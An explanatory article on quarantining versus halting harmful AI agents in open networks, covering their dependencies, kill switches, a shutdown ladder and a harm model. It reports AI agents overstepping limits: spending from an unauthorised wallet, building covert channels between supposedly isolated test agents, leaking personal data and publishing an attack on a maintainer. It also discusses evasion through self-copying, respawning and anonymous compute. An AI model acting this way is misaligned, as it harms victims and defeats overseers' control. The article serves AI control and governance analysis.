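# Quarantining or Halting a Harmful Agent in a Decentralized Network

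## Open agent networks and what a running agent depends on

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, online services and other agents. Most agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads the task and picks an action, such as running a script or filling in a web form. Ordinary software around the model carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action.

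Most agents work for a person or a company that can switch them off. An agent in an open network may have no such owner, or one nobody can find. If it starts doing harm, such as defrauding people or breaking into computers, others in the network can try to quarantine it (refuse to deal with it) or halt it (stop it from running). How well either works depends on what the agent needs to run and who supplies it.

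### What makes a network of agents decentralized

On an online marketplace, a cheating seller has the operator to fear. The operator closes the account, and the seller is gone from the whole marketplace at once. A decentralized agent network has nobody in that position. It is a network in which agents and services find, message and pay one another through open protocols, run on machines that belong to many independent hosts, and answer to no operator with the power to remove a participant from the whole. (An open protocol is a public set of rules for exchanging messages, which anyone may build software for, as with email. A host is whoever runs the machine that an agent's software runs on.)

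Open agent networks run on the ordinary internet. *Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed design for such a network, uses "decentralized" to mean that agents do not depend on any single platform for identity, messaging or payment. Some of the parts already exist. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent publishes a card listing its skills, so that agents from other organizations can find it and give it work. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a public record of which many independent computers keep identical copies. It gives every agent a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier" that no platform issues or can take back.

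The registry makes the open network look bigger than it is. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the entries on three blockchains up to May 2026 and found mostly placeholders. Only 3% of the entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file with at least one live service.

Agents are already decentralized in a looser sense. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that different parties build agents on different models and for different purposes, so a group of agents has no natural central point of control. Control can also be divided within a single agent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* on a workshop of thirty experts, who noted that one agent may combine a model, a coordinating framework, plugins and sub-agents from different contributors.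 After an accident, it can be hard to work out who controlled the critical decision.

In such a network, a host can still remove an agent from its own machine and a shop can still refuse the agent's order, but nobody can issue a refusal that binds everyone else.

### Wallets, smart contracts and trusted execution environments

A crypto wallet is essentially a pair of linked numbers: a public key, which determines the address others send money to, and a private key, which signs outgoing payments. Whoever has the private key controls the money. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that banks require a passport or company registration to open an account, but any program can generate a key pair without asking anyone.

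A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, and the network's computers run it exactly as written. In Xu's example, one agent hires another through a contract. The first agent deposits the payment in the contract, the second submits proof of the finished work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money. Once a contract is live, its author usually cannot withdraw it.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It can also produce signed evidence of which program is running inside. An agent can generate its private key in there, and then nobody, its own developer included, can extract the key or sign in the agent's place. (The seal is imperfect: Allen and colleagues note that these environments do not by design withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware, and that flaws in them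 have leaked secrets before.)

An agent with all three can still be stopped, because its language model runs on a particular machine whose owner can switch it off. A trusted execution environment keeps the agent's secrets from the owner but does not prevent the owner from shutting the machine down. Smart contracts, by contrast, are close to unstoppable. Halting a single one, The DAO in 2016, took a contested change to the entire Ethereum network, as Hu and Fangting (2026) recall in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*. But a language model needs far too much computation to run as a smart contract, because every validating computer in the network repeats every step of a contract, which makes computation there expensive.

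### Six things a running agent needs

The blog post *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists five things that others should be able to take away from an AI system separately: model weights, credentials, money, computing and network access. An agent that trades, hires or sells also needs a sixth thing, another party to deal with.

An agent needs a **model**, which it can either use through a provider or run from a copy. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers and exchanges text with the agent over the internet. The provider can close the agent's account at any time. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, accepts cryptocurrency, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). An agent with a wallet could buy access there, though OpenRouter could still refuse it. Some developers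 instead publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, as Meta did with Llama. Anyone with a copy can keep running it, and the developer cannot recall it. An agent that uses such a copy no longer depends on the model's supplier, but it needs a much more powerful machine and so depends more on its host.

A running agent needs a machine, usually one hosted by a cloud company that knows who its customer is and can shut down that customer's servers. Akash is a marketplace where many separate owners rent out computing power, including the graphics chips that models run on. Each owner can also refuse an agent, but the agent can then try another owner.

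**Credentials.** Platforms, banks and governments issue the logins, access keys and proofs of identity that they recognize, and each can usually cancel what it issued. Agents struggle to get these credentials on their own. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks and had to create the agents' accounts, because an agent could not obtain "an identity, a wallet, or standing" by itself. The claim about wallets seems too strong if Xu is right that generating keys requires nobody's permission, but other evidence supports the claim for accounts on ordinary platforms. Allen and colleagues cite tests by Black and colleagues in which models that tried to set up copies of themselves on outside machines struggled with identity verification in particular, though newer models may get further.

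An agent that keeps its credentials secret from everyone else still depends on whoever issued them. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent, tee_hee_he, whose login for the social network X existed only inside a trusted execution environment, so no developer could post in its name during the run. X could still have suspended the account. Nobody can cancel an agent's *ERC-8004* entry, but other parties are free to ignore it. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake identities among 59% to 91% of the reviewers who rate these agents, depending on the blockchain, so the ratings are little help to a stranger deciding whether to honour an entry.

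An agent or someone else has to pay for its model access, servers and transaction fees. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports a case from June 2026 in which an OpenAI research model working on a crypto trading app needed tokens for the fees on a test network. It failed to get free ones, so it paid from a funded wallet that it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value, but the case shows that an agent can need funds to carry out its task.

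Who can cut off an agent's money depends on the form the money takes. Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the protocol level, but the money in it may be easier to reach. Agents pay overwhelmingly in stablecoins, tokens that track the dollar. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, the companies behind the two best-known stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade, also uses "wallet" for accounts that a company keeps on the agent's behalf, and the company can refuse transactions from those accounts.

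A running agent needs a **network connection**, which the host's internet provider supplies and can cut off. But the provider sees a customer and a stream of data, and may not know that an agent is behind them. An agent's traffic can also go through other people's connections. Grass, a company that gathers web data for AI developers, pays people to share their idle home bandwidth and collects the data through their connections. Grass sells data, not connections for agents, but if an agent had a similar arrangement, its traffic would appear to websites to come from someone's home.

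A **counterparty** is anyone whose consent or cooperation an agent needs for a transaction, such as a customer, a shop, an exchange or another agent. Any of them can refuse. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking AI agents that can pay in crypto. The OpenLife agents had a similar problem when they tried to earn enough to support themselves and found one channel after another closed to them. In response, they moved to platforms that suited them better and switched from mass posting to building relationships.

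### A company's agent and an agent on its own

An ordinary retailer that runs a customer-service agent rents the servers, pays the bills, issues the logins and brings in the customers through its own website. It often buys the model from another firm, but on its own account. Qu and colleagues put agents like this on the lowest of their four levels of independence, where termination is "trivial" because the sponsor, here the retailer, can stop the process or revoke the credentials without having to persuade any outsider.

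Agents at the other end rent permissionless computing, which needs nobody's prior approval, and pay from their own wallets. The Automaton, an agent template from a project named Conway, is designed to operate this way. According to the crypto publication Bankless, the accompanying market, Conway Cloud, sells servers and model access for stablecoins without an account or an identity check. Spore.fun, which started in 2024, goes further. Hu and Fangting describe its agents as running on a blockchain that uses trusted execution environments, where they hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to cover their costs and produce successor agents.

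Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet gives an agent automation, because it can pay without a human approving each step, but that whoever operates the models or servers it relies on may still shut those down. For example, anyone may enter Conway Cloud without permission, but one person seems able to close it. Its creator, who goes by Sigil, wrote of personally buying more servers for it. Hu and Fangting describe infrastructure built so that no one can shut an agent down, but their work is speculative design based on an imaginary standard from 2035, so Allen and colleagues are the more reliable source on this point. Qu and colleagues argue that even an agent that covers all its own costs remains tied to its host until it can move or copy itself to other machines. Such agents are uncommon so far. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, places them among its emptiest categories.

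"Nobody can switch it off" is shorthand, because every running copy of an agent sits on a machine that somebody could unplug. But that person may be hard to find or unwilling, and there may be dozens of such people, each in a different country. The people the agent harms have no authority over any of them, but they can control their own dealings with the agent. Hu and Fangting, borrowing from the management of invasive species, expect such agents to be controlled by "quarantine rather than culling", in which websites drop the agent from their listings, stablecoin issuers freeze its funds, and data services stop answering it. The agent may keep running throughout. If nobody can switch it off, how much does it help when everyone who is willing refuses to deal with it?

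## What it means to quarantine an agent and what it means to halt it

Halting an agent stops the program itself, whereas quarantining it can mean only keeping it out of other people's affairs. Common usage blurs this distinction by applying "quarantine" to agents that have stopped. The trade publication TechTarget uses "session quarantine" for a pause in an agent's work, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a design for economies of agents, draws its quarantine boundary around the agents "whose execution is suspended". The older sense of quarantine, in which a person is isolated but still active, suits an open network better, because the parties there can refuse to deal with an agent but usually cannot suspend it.

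### The network as a graph

Picture the network as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point is a party, such as the agent, its host, a stablecoin issuer, a shop or another agent. A link joins the agent to any party that deals with it, for instance by renting it a server or accepting its payments. The compliant network is the set of parties that will act on a warning or an order to refuse the agent. Call the agent *a*, the compliant network *C*, and the agent's lineage (all the copies descended from the same original) *L*. Then:

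- **Quarantine**, or isolation, removes every link between *a* and the members of *C*.
- A **halt** ends the process of *a*, so that it computes nothing and takes no further action.
- A **full halt** ends the process of every instance in *L*.

Quarantine depends on what other parties do, so an investigator could confirm it from the records of everyone in *C* without knowing where the agent is. To confirm a halt, the investigator would have to find the machine, because a halt is a change in the agent itself. The two can look identical from a distance, since the agent goes quiet either way. *HGC* (2026), a specification for companies that switch between agent providers, has a related rule that a missing record must not count as proof that an action had no effect.

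Quarantine is also always relative to particular parties, so an agent that has lost every link to *C* may still have many links to parties outside it. A link here is something a party can end by refusing to deal with the agent. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can't end that access by refusing, because it never agreed to deal with the agent.

Quarantine and halting can each happen without the other. An agent that runs a downloaded model on a machine in its backer's garage will keep running even if every bank, shop and website refuses it. If the owner of an ordinary agent switches it off for the night, it has halted, but its accounts, wallet and customers are still there, and it can pick up where it left off if anyone restarts it from a backup.

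*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar distinction for far larger emergencies. Its plan starts with containment, during which "survival in a contained state is permissible", and then neutralizes the threat. Lifting containment before the threat is neutralized would restore the original danger. Containment here is broader than quarantine, because it denies an AI system its data centres, networks, robots, factories and power, and several of those measures would halt the system.

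The two goals overlap at the host, because a host that refuses an agent both removes a link and ends the process. So an agent can survive a complete quarantine only if its host is outside *C*, perhaps because the host is unwilling or hard to find. Whoever supplies the machine's electricity must also be outside *C*, as must whoever supplies the agent's model, unless the agent has its own copy of the weights.

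Engineers who run computer clusters have long had both options. When one machine malfunctions, they can deny it access to the disks it shares with the others, or they can switch it off. Either protects the data on the disks.

Cutting an agent's links does nothing about what it has already passed on. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a smart-home system. A planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry, and the assistant then answered users' questions and switched a lamp on and off. When the researchers blocked the schedule before the assistant had read it, no bad lamp commands went through. When they blocked it 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, 13 went through per run, the same number as with no intervention. Stopping the assistant as well prevented the bad commands, but users then got no answers.

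*Airlock* records which agent read what, so that it can trace bad data forward and act only on the agents that the data reached. It relies on supervising software on every host, which all agents must go through. An open network has no such software, so each party must decide for itself whether to refuse agents that have dealt with the harmful one, and a willing middleman outside *C* can keep buying and selling on the harmful agent's behalf.

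### Smaller measures

Revoking a credential removes one or a few of an agent's links. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently deletes its identity. De-provisioning works only if every organization that recognized the identity learns of the deletion. Otherwise the agent keeps "orphaned privileges" at the organizations that did not. Even complete de-provisioning leaves the agent's process running and does not affect its crypto wallet.

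*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes contract terms for the use of agents, calls revocation a "legal kill switch" because it invalidates every credential derived from the one revoked, including those of any sub-agents. Revocation determines what the agents may lawfully do, and any service that checks credentials will turn them away, but a sub-agent that needs no credentials for its work can continue.

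A rate limit reduces how many messages an agent can send or how much money it can spend per hour. This may make a fraud unprofitable, but it is not quarantine, because the agent's link stays in place.

A pause is a halt that somebody intends to undo. A paused agent does nothing, but it keeps its memory, keys and place in the task, so the pause is only as secure as the controls over who can end it.

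Deleting one instance halts only that instance. *AI Agent Containment vs. Endpoint Isolation*, a page from the security vendor Zentera, warns that agents "respawn trivially" and that a process killed and relaunched must come back already contained. OpenAI faced a harder version of this problem in July 2026, when agents in its internal cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. As Zhan and colleagues recount, OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the store, but newly started agents built another board within two days. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

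A full halt has to stop every copy of the agent, including copies nobody has listed. Quarantine has a similar problem, because a shop that refuses one wallet address may still be serving a copy of the same agent under another. Zentera's broadest block covers every present and future instance that matches a description, such as the agent's version or a fingerprint of its model file. A company can check those details on its own computers, but someone dealing with an agent on an open network usually sees only its address.

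### Which parts count as the agent

Suppose two agents that trade tokens are identical except that one uses a hosted model and the other has its own copy of the weights. If every model provider refuses to serve them, the agent with its own copy carries on as before, while the other immediately loses the ability to choose actions. But *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt agents, points out that when a model stops responding, the program around it keeps running, and so may the tool calls it has already issued. The program might, for example, retry the provider every minute. The refusal has therefore halted the agent if "agent" means whatever makes the decisions, but not if it means the program.

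Suppose fifty agents run a fraud together, and someone cuts every channel between them but leaves each one on the internet, where it can still write to victims and rent servers. Each agent is at most partially quarantined, because it has lost one kind of link and kept the rest. If the group counts as one agent, the cut is closer to a halt, because the group can no longer plan or divide up its work. *The Law of Stop* treats the agents' shared channel in the July incident as a separate place to intervene, which its own list of intervention points had left out. However, agents with internet access can probably find a new channel, since any site that lets them post will do.

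In the third case, an agent's harmful effects continue after it halts. Suppose an agent puts money into a smart contract that pays a hacker every month on request. The hacker still gets paid after the host switches the agent off. *Airlock* gives running tasks and scheduled effects separate switches, apparently to address this problem. The problem rarely arose in its tests. Of the 76 harmful effects that were still preventable when the alarm went off, agents had already issued only one. The rest would have come from work the agents had not yet done, so halting the right agents would have prevented nearly all of them. However, those tests involved ordinary faults. An agent that expected to be stopped could fund a contract in advance, and a live contract is hard to cancel.

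Whether the agent in these cases is running depends on which components count as part of it, so people who agree on the facts could still disagree. A workable rule is to count what the agent holds and runs itself: its program, its memory, its keys, and the weights if it has a copy. Services that other parties operate are outside it. Under this rule, refusing the agent access to a hosted model quarantines it. This also halts its decision-making, though the remaining program may need to be switched off separately. Fifty cooperating agents count as fifty agents. The contract is also outside the agent, so any payments it makes after the agent has halted are residual harm, meaning harm that continues after an intervention. An investigator following the hacker's money might reasonably count different components as part of the agent.

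### A ladder of six responses

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control. The last is cutting the system's electricity, and the paper is about whether US authorities could stop a system that way. The final column classifies each response by the definitions above.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail | Quarantine or halt |
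|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | Neither |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection or credential revocation | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about | Quarantine |
| 3. Model-level shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control | Halt, for instances the developer runs |
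| 4. Facility-level shutdown | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Halt, for everything in the building |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties control the routes, and one missed route is enough | Quarantine |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad | Halt |

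A quarantine can be more drastic than a halt. Colgan and colleagues put the power cut last because it is the least precise and most costly response, and by the same logic, forcing a whole facility off the internet comes after asking its operator to shut it down. Cutting off one agent's login is mild, but disconnecting the building it runs in also disconnects every other customer inside.

Shutting down the model, rung 3, is a halt only if the developer also runs the agent. When somebody else runs the agent and only rents the model, the shutdown is a refusal by an outside supplier, as with the token traders. *The Law of Stop* warns that cutting an agent's access to a tool, a smaller form of rung 2, may not stop the agent either, because the program may retry, substitute another tool or find another route.

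Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. Rung 1 fails because falsified logs hide this activity from the firm's own monitoring. Rung 2 fails because the agent creates so many credentials that no complete list of them exists. Rung 3 fails because the model's developer licensed the weights and has no control over the adapted agent. The remaining measures target the building where the agent runs, so someone has to know which building that is.

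Colgan and colleagues explicitly limit their paper to agents that could not quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They say that if an agent can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, shutting it down is unlikely to work. If an agent rents computing from one anonymous owner after another, rungs 4 and 6 would each halt an instance in one place, and the order would have to be repeated at the next. The ladder also has no rung for payment firms, customers or other agents, who are often the only parties in an open network with any hold over an agent.

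### What commercial kill switches do

The term "kill switch" suggests a halt. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which introduces a test of kill switches, uses the term this way, to mean a mechanism that halts a task in progress before any harmful action completes. Others use it more loosely. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), the legal scholar Eran Kahana describes it as a collection of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act likewise covers both terminating access and shutting a system down.

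Several products on sale in 2026 isolate an agent without halting it. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a page of product documentation, describes an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's identity at a model proxy, the gateway through which a company's agents reach their language models. When an administrator clicks "Quarantine agent", the gateway refuses that identity until someone restores access with another click. The documentation says that this "stops the agent from acting". That is roughly true if the agent has no other way to reach a model, which MuleSoft's customers can arrange. But the switch doesn't stop the agent's process, so an agent with its own weights, or with an account at another provider, would keep going.

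Rencore, which sells tools for managing Microsoft software, also has an action that it calls a kill switch. The action disables the account behind a type of agent by setting the accountEnabled field on its identity record to false. The agent stops running only if it needs that account for its next step.

Zentera says that its containment removes an agent's network access but does not by itself stop programs or file access on the local machine, which need separate controls. This limited containment can be an advantage for a company. When an engineer's whole computer is isolated to stop one coding agent, the engineer loses a day's work, so people hesitate to do it. They can cut off just the agent in seconds and reverse a mistake in minutes.

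Some controls act on the process itself. The "hard stop" that TechTarget describes terminates the containers an agent runs in, as well as its connections and keys. OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers, and Microsoft (2026) announced policies that block common ways of running it on company-managed Windows devices. Both controls need a single organization in charge of the machines.

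OpenAI has the clearest example of a fast stop. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains its models from training to release, including through Control Room, a central system for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Model output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

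The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that the stop happens in the layer of servers that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into a particular program. The 35-second delay occurs because servers cache the result of their last permission check for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

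Because OpenAI runs the model, this is much closer to a halt than blocking a login, although the program around the model may still need to be stopped separately. The 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to stop the job. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

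Control Room covers only models that run on OpenAI's research infrastructure.

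## When cutting an agent off is enough to end the harm

Most people who encounter a harmful agent have nothing like Control Room and can only refuse to deal with it. That is enough to stop some harms. For example, a fraudulent seller can't defraud anyone if nobody buys from it, even if it is still running.

The case for relying on isolation alone rests on four premises:

1. The harm needs a counterparty's cooperation each time it happens.
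2. Nearly everyone who could cooperate refuses.
3. They refuse before the agent takes a step that nobody can reverse.
4. Nothing the agent has already released goes on doing damage.

If all four are true, the harm practically ends when the refusals take effect, and halting the agent adds little. But any one of them can be false while the others are true.

### Harm that needs someone's cooperation

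A counterparty cooperates whenever it does something it could have refused to do, even if the agent has deceived it. A shopper who pays for a camera that doesn't exist has cooperated in this sense, so a warning can stop the next shopper from paying. Organizations can also prepare their own agents to refuse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations whose agents deal with outsiders, recommends an explicit policy on which outside counterparties those agents may engage, how much may be at stake, how much verification to require, and what behaviour should make the agents withdraw.

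No such policy helps the victim of a break-in, such as the hospital that never agreed to deal with the agent. To protect itself, the hospital has to fix the software flaw or cancel the stolen password that let the agent in, as it would with a human intruder.

An intruder still needs somebody's cooperation, such as a company that rents it a server, but that company has much less reason to refuse than the counterparty in a fraud. The counterparty is the victim and will want to stop dealing with the agent as soon as it discovers the fraud. The intruder's host loses nothing when a hospital's records go missing, and the intruder may be a paying customer.

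The words "each time" in the premise also matter, because needing someone else's cooperation once is not enough. The agent in its backer's garage needed a seller on the day the backer bought the computer, but it would keep running even if every computer shop refused to deal with it a week later.

### Refusal by nearly everyone

Coverage, for any given thing an agent needs, is the share of possible providers who refuse the agent. How much coverage is enough depends on the harm. If 95% of shoppers refuse a fraudulent seller, the fraud falls by roughly 95%, but an agent that needs only one server can carry on after 95% of hosts refuse it by renting from one of the others.

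An agent can also come back under a new wallet address, since, as Allen and colleagues note, cryptocurrency accounts require no identification.

Some counterparties can't refuse to deal with an agent. A smart contract that exchanges one token for another will trade with any address that sends it a valid transaction, unless its author built in a way to block some of them. Allen and colleagues point out that blockchains aim to stay available to users even when an adversary controls some of the computers that run them. This availability protects dissidents, but it also protects harmful agents from being cut off.

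Refusal also has to last as long as the agent keeps running. Gruetzemacher expects that a rogue AI system that survived containment would probably not make itself known, and that people would be tempted to restore the infrastructure they had disabled. On a smaller scale, a marketplace could clear its old block list after six months without incident, which would let the agent back in.

It is harder to say whether other agents would join in refusing. The best evidence comes from a small experiment in February 2026, described in *Agents of Chaos*. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to Discord, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher asked two of the agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file on their owner's system. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When both later posted summaries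 of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their files, and Mira replied that it would stop complying.

The agents exchanged warnings without being told to, which is encouraging for isolation. But the researchers found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may well have complied the next time. Warnings can also be wrong. An agent outside the experiment put a third agent, Ash, on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. The supposedly stolen password was fictional, and the researcher who sent it had also asked Ash to delete the email about it.

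### Refusal in time

A seller that cheats people out of fifty dollars at a time can do only limited damage before the first complaints. Even if other agents are late in refusing to deal with it, they still protect most of the people it would eventually have cheated. But a leak can do all its harm in one message, before anyone cuts the agent off.

Shapira and colleagues planted a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details in a mailbox managed by an agent named Jarvis. Jarvis refused a stranger's request for the Social Security number, but when the stranger asked for the full email instead, Jarvis sent it with all of those details included. Even if every party on the internet had refused to deal with Jarvis a minute later, it would not have helped the owner, because the stranger already had the information.

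People are slow to refuse to deal with a harmful agent because somebody has to notice the harm, work out which agent caused it and convince others. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent may act faster than a person could review its actions. Irreversible payments, such as most cryptocurrency payments, make the problem worse. A buyer who has paid a fraudulent seller can warn other buyers but can't have the network reverse the payment.

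The best remedy is a limit that applies before anyone suspects an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends exposure limits, which cap what an organization's agents may risk with an unfamiliar counterparty. With a $200 cap, the organization loses at most $200 to a fraudulent agent before cutting it off. It also recommends rate limits on an organization's own agents, similar to the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock exchanges. It acknowledges that the thresholds are difficult to choose. A limit low enough to contain a fraud will also hold up a lot of honest business.

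### What the agent leaves behind

A published accusation, a leaked file or a stolen password can still do damage after the agent is cut off. Bad data that other agents have picked up, like the corrupted schedule in the smart-home tests, can too. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent that fails or is manipulated can also cause failures in the agents that depend on it.

An accusation the agent has published or a password it has exposed can keep doing harm after the agent is isolated. That is a good objection to the claim that isolation ends the harm, but it doesn't justify a halt, because switching the agent off doesn't take down the accusation or change the password either. Similarly, once data has leaked, neither halting the agent nor refusing to deal with it can undo the leak.

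Halting an agent works better than isolating it when the agent can still cause harm without anyone's cooperation, or when too many parties are still cooperating with it. Either way, someone has to separately clean up what the agent has left behind, by deleting posts, cancelling passwords or telling people that what they read was false.

### Splitting the harm into parts

Most agents that cause serious trouble will cause more than one sort of harm, so it helps to divide up the total:

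- **Dependent harm** can continue only while members of the compliant network keep dealing with the agent. Isolation reduces it.
- **Self-contained harm** is harm the agent can go on causing with what it already holds. Isolation leaves it as it was, and a halt ends it.
- **Damage already done** includes whatever earlier actions go on causing. Neither isolation nor a halt affects it.

Let *D* be the dependent harm per hour and *S* the self-contained harm per hour. Isolation takes effect at hour *t* and blocks a share *b* of the dependent harm, and a halt follows at hour *T*. Leaving aside damage already done, the total harm is:

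*(D + S) × t + (S + (1 − b) × D) × (T − t)*

The first part of the formula covers the time before isolation, when the agent does harm at the full rate. The second part covers the time between isolation and the halt, when the self-contained harm continues along with the small fraction of the dependent harm that isolation does not stop.

In this example with invented numbers, an agent does 100 units of harm an hour. Isolation at hour 1 blocks 95% of the dependent harm. Investigators take three days to find the machine, so the halt comes at hour 72.

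| | 90% of harm is dependent | 10% of harm is dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per hour after isolation | 14.5 | 90.5 |
| Total with isolation at hour 1 and a halt at hour 72 | about 1,130 | about 6,526 |
| Total with only the halt at hour 72 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

When most of the harm is dependent, isolation prevents about 84% of it. To do as well without isolation, investigators would have to halt the agent by about hour 11. When most of the harm is self-contained, isolation prevents only about 9%, and halting the agent at hour 65 would prevent as much. Isolation is equally fast and thorough in both cases, so the difference in results comes only from what the agent was doing.

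Without a halt, the mostly dependent agent needs about 20 days in isolation to do as much harm as it would have done in three days unrestrained. The mostly self-contained agent needs about 80 hours, which is hardly a delay. So isolation can be enough for a few weeks but not permanently, especially if 14.5 units an hour is still a lot of harm.

Harm from what the agent has already done can be much larger than these differences. Suppose the agent also posted stolen records in its first hour, and strangers use them to cause another 20 units of harm every hour after that. Halting the agent doesn't stop this harm, which adds 1,420 units to every total by hour 72 and more than doubles the best result in the table.

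The example assumes that the agent behaves the same way after people refuse to deal with it, but it might not. A fraudulent seller that has lost its customers could start breaking into their accounts, which would turn dependent harm into self-contained harm. The figure of 10% or 90% therefore describes the agent before isolation, and anyone who relies on it should keep monitoring the agent afterwards.

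### Which harms depend on cooperation

The table below assumes that the agent has its own copy of a model and a host that will not refuse to run it, because a refusal would halt the agent on that host.

| Harm | Does isolation end it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent selling | Yes | Every new loss needs a buyer who pays. |
| Spam | Mostly | Mail providers and platforms have to carry the messages. Spam that sells something also needs buyers and a way to take their payments. |
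| Market manipulation | Mostly, if a company runs the exchange | The exchange has to accept the agent's orders. An exchange made of smart contracts may accept orders from any address. |
| Manipulating other agents | Mostly | The other agents have to read the messages and act on them. Instructions they have already saved may keep working. |
| Publishing a personal attack | Only further attacks | A website has to host each new post. Earlier posts and copies stay up until somebody removes them. |
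| Leaking stolen data | Only further leaks, and not reliably | The agent needs somewhere to put the files, but one willing site is enough, and nobody can recall the copies. |
| Breaking into systems | No | The victim never agreed to deal with the agent, so it has no consent to withdraw. |
| Dangerous research on the agent's own hardware | No | The agent already has the model, the machine and the data it needs. |
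| Copying itself | Only onto rented machines | A host can refuse to rent to it. Copying onto machines that the agent controls or has broken into needs nobody's consent. |

Whether isolation can stop dangerous research may depend on how far the work has progressed. An agent can design a toxin alone on its own computer, but it needs materials and a laboratory to make it, so suppliers can stop it at that stage by refusing to deal with it. Their refusal is not enough if the agent has already published the design, because anyone else with a laboratory could then make the toxin.

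Copying matters more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests, because every copy can do everything else listed there. According to Qu and colleagues, a lineage survives only if new copies start running faster than other parties can take them down. Hosts can slow the spread by refusing to rent machines to the agent, and halting individual copies speeds up their removal. If the agent spreads through break-ins, however, refusals by hosts do little to slow it, and stopping it depends almost entirely on halting copies.

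### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun and running on OpenClaw software proposed a change to matplotlib, a free plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that he closed the request because the project requires a human who understands each new contribution. The agent then researched his past work and personal information and published a long post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

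Closing the request was a small act of isolation, and it kept the agent's code out of matplotlib. The attack came afterwards, in response. The agent needed Shambaugh's consent to contribute code but not to write about him. The case is also a real example of an agent switching to a different harm after a refusal, although a human may have been more involved than it appears. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

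The table is fairly accurate in this case. The agent ran its blog, comments and code submissions through GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, so GitHub could have ended all three by closing one account. That would have been worth doing because, according to activity records that Shambaugh assembled with a reader's help, the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work, and the agent kept trying to submit code to other projects.

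But the post could keep doing harm without the agent. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its version of events. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story and printed quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, though it later withdrew the article. The agent had nothing to do with those quotations, so cutting it off or switching it off after the post went up would not have prevented them.

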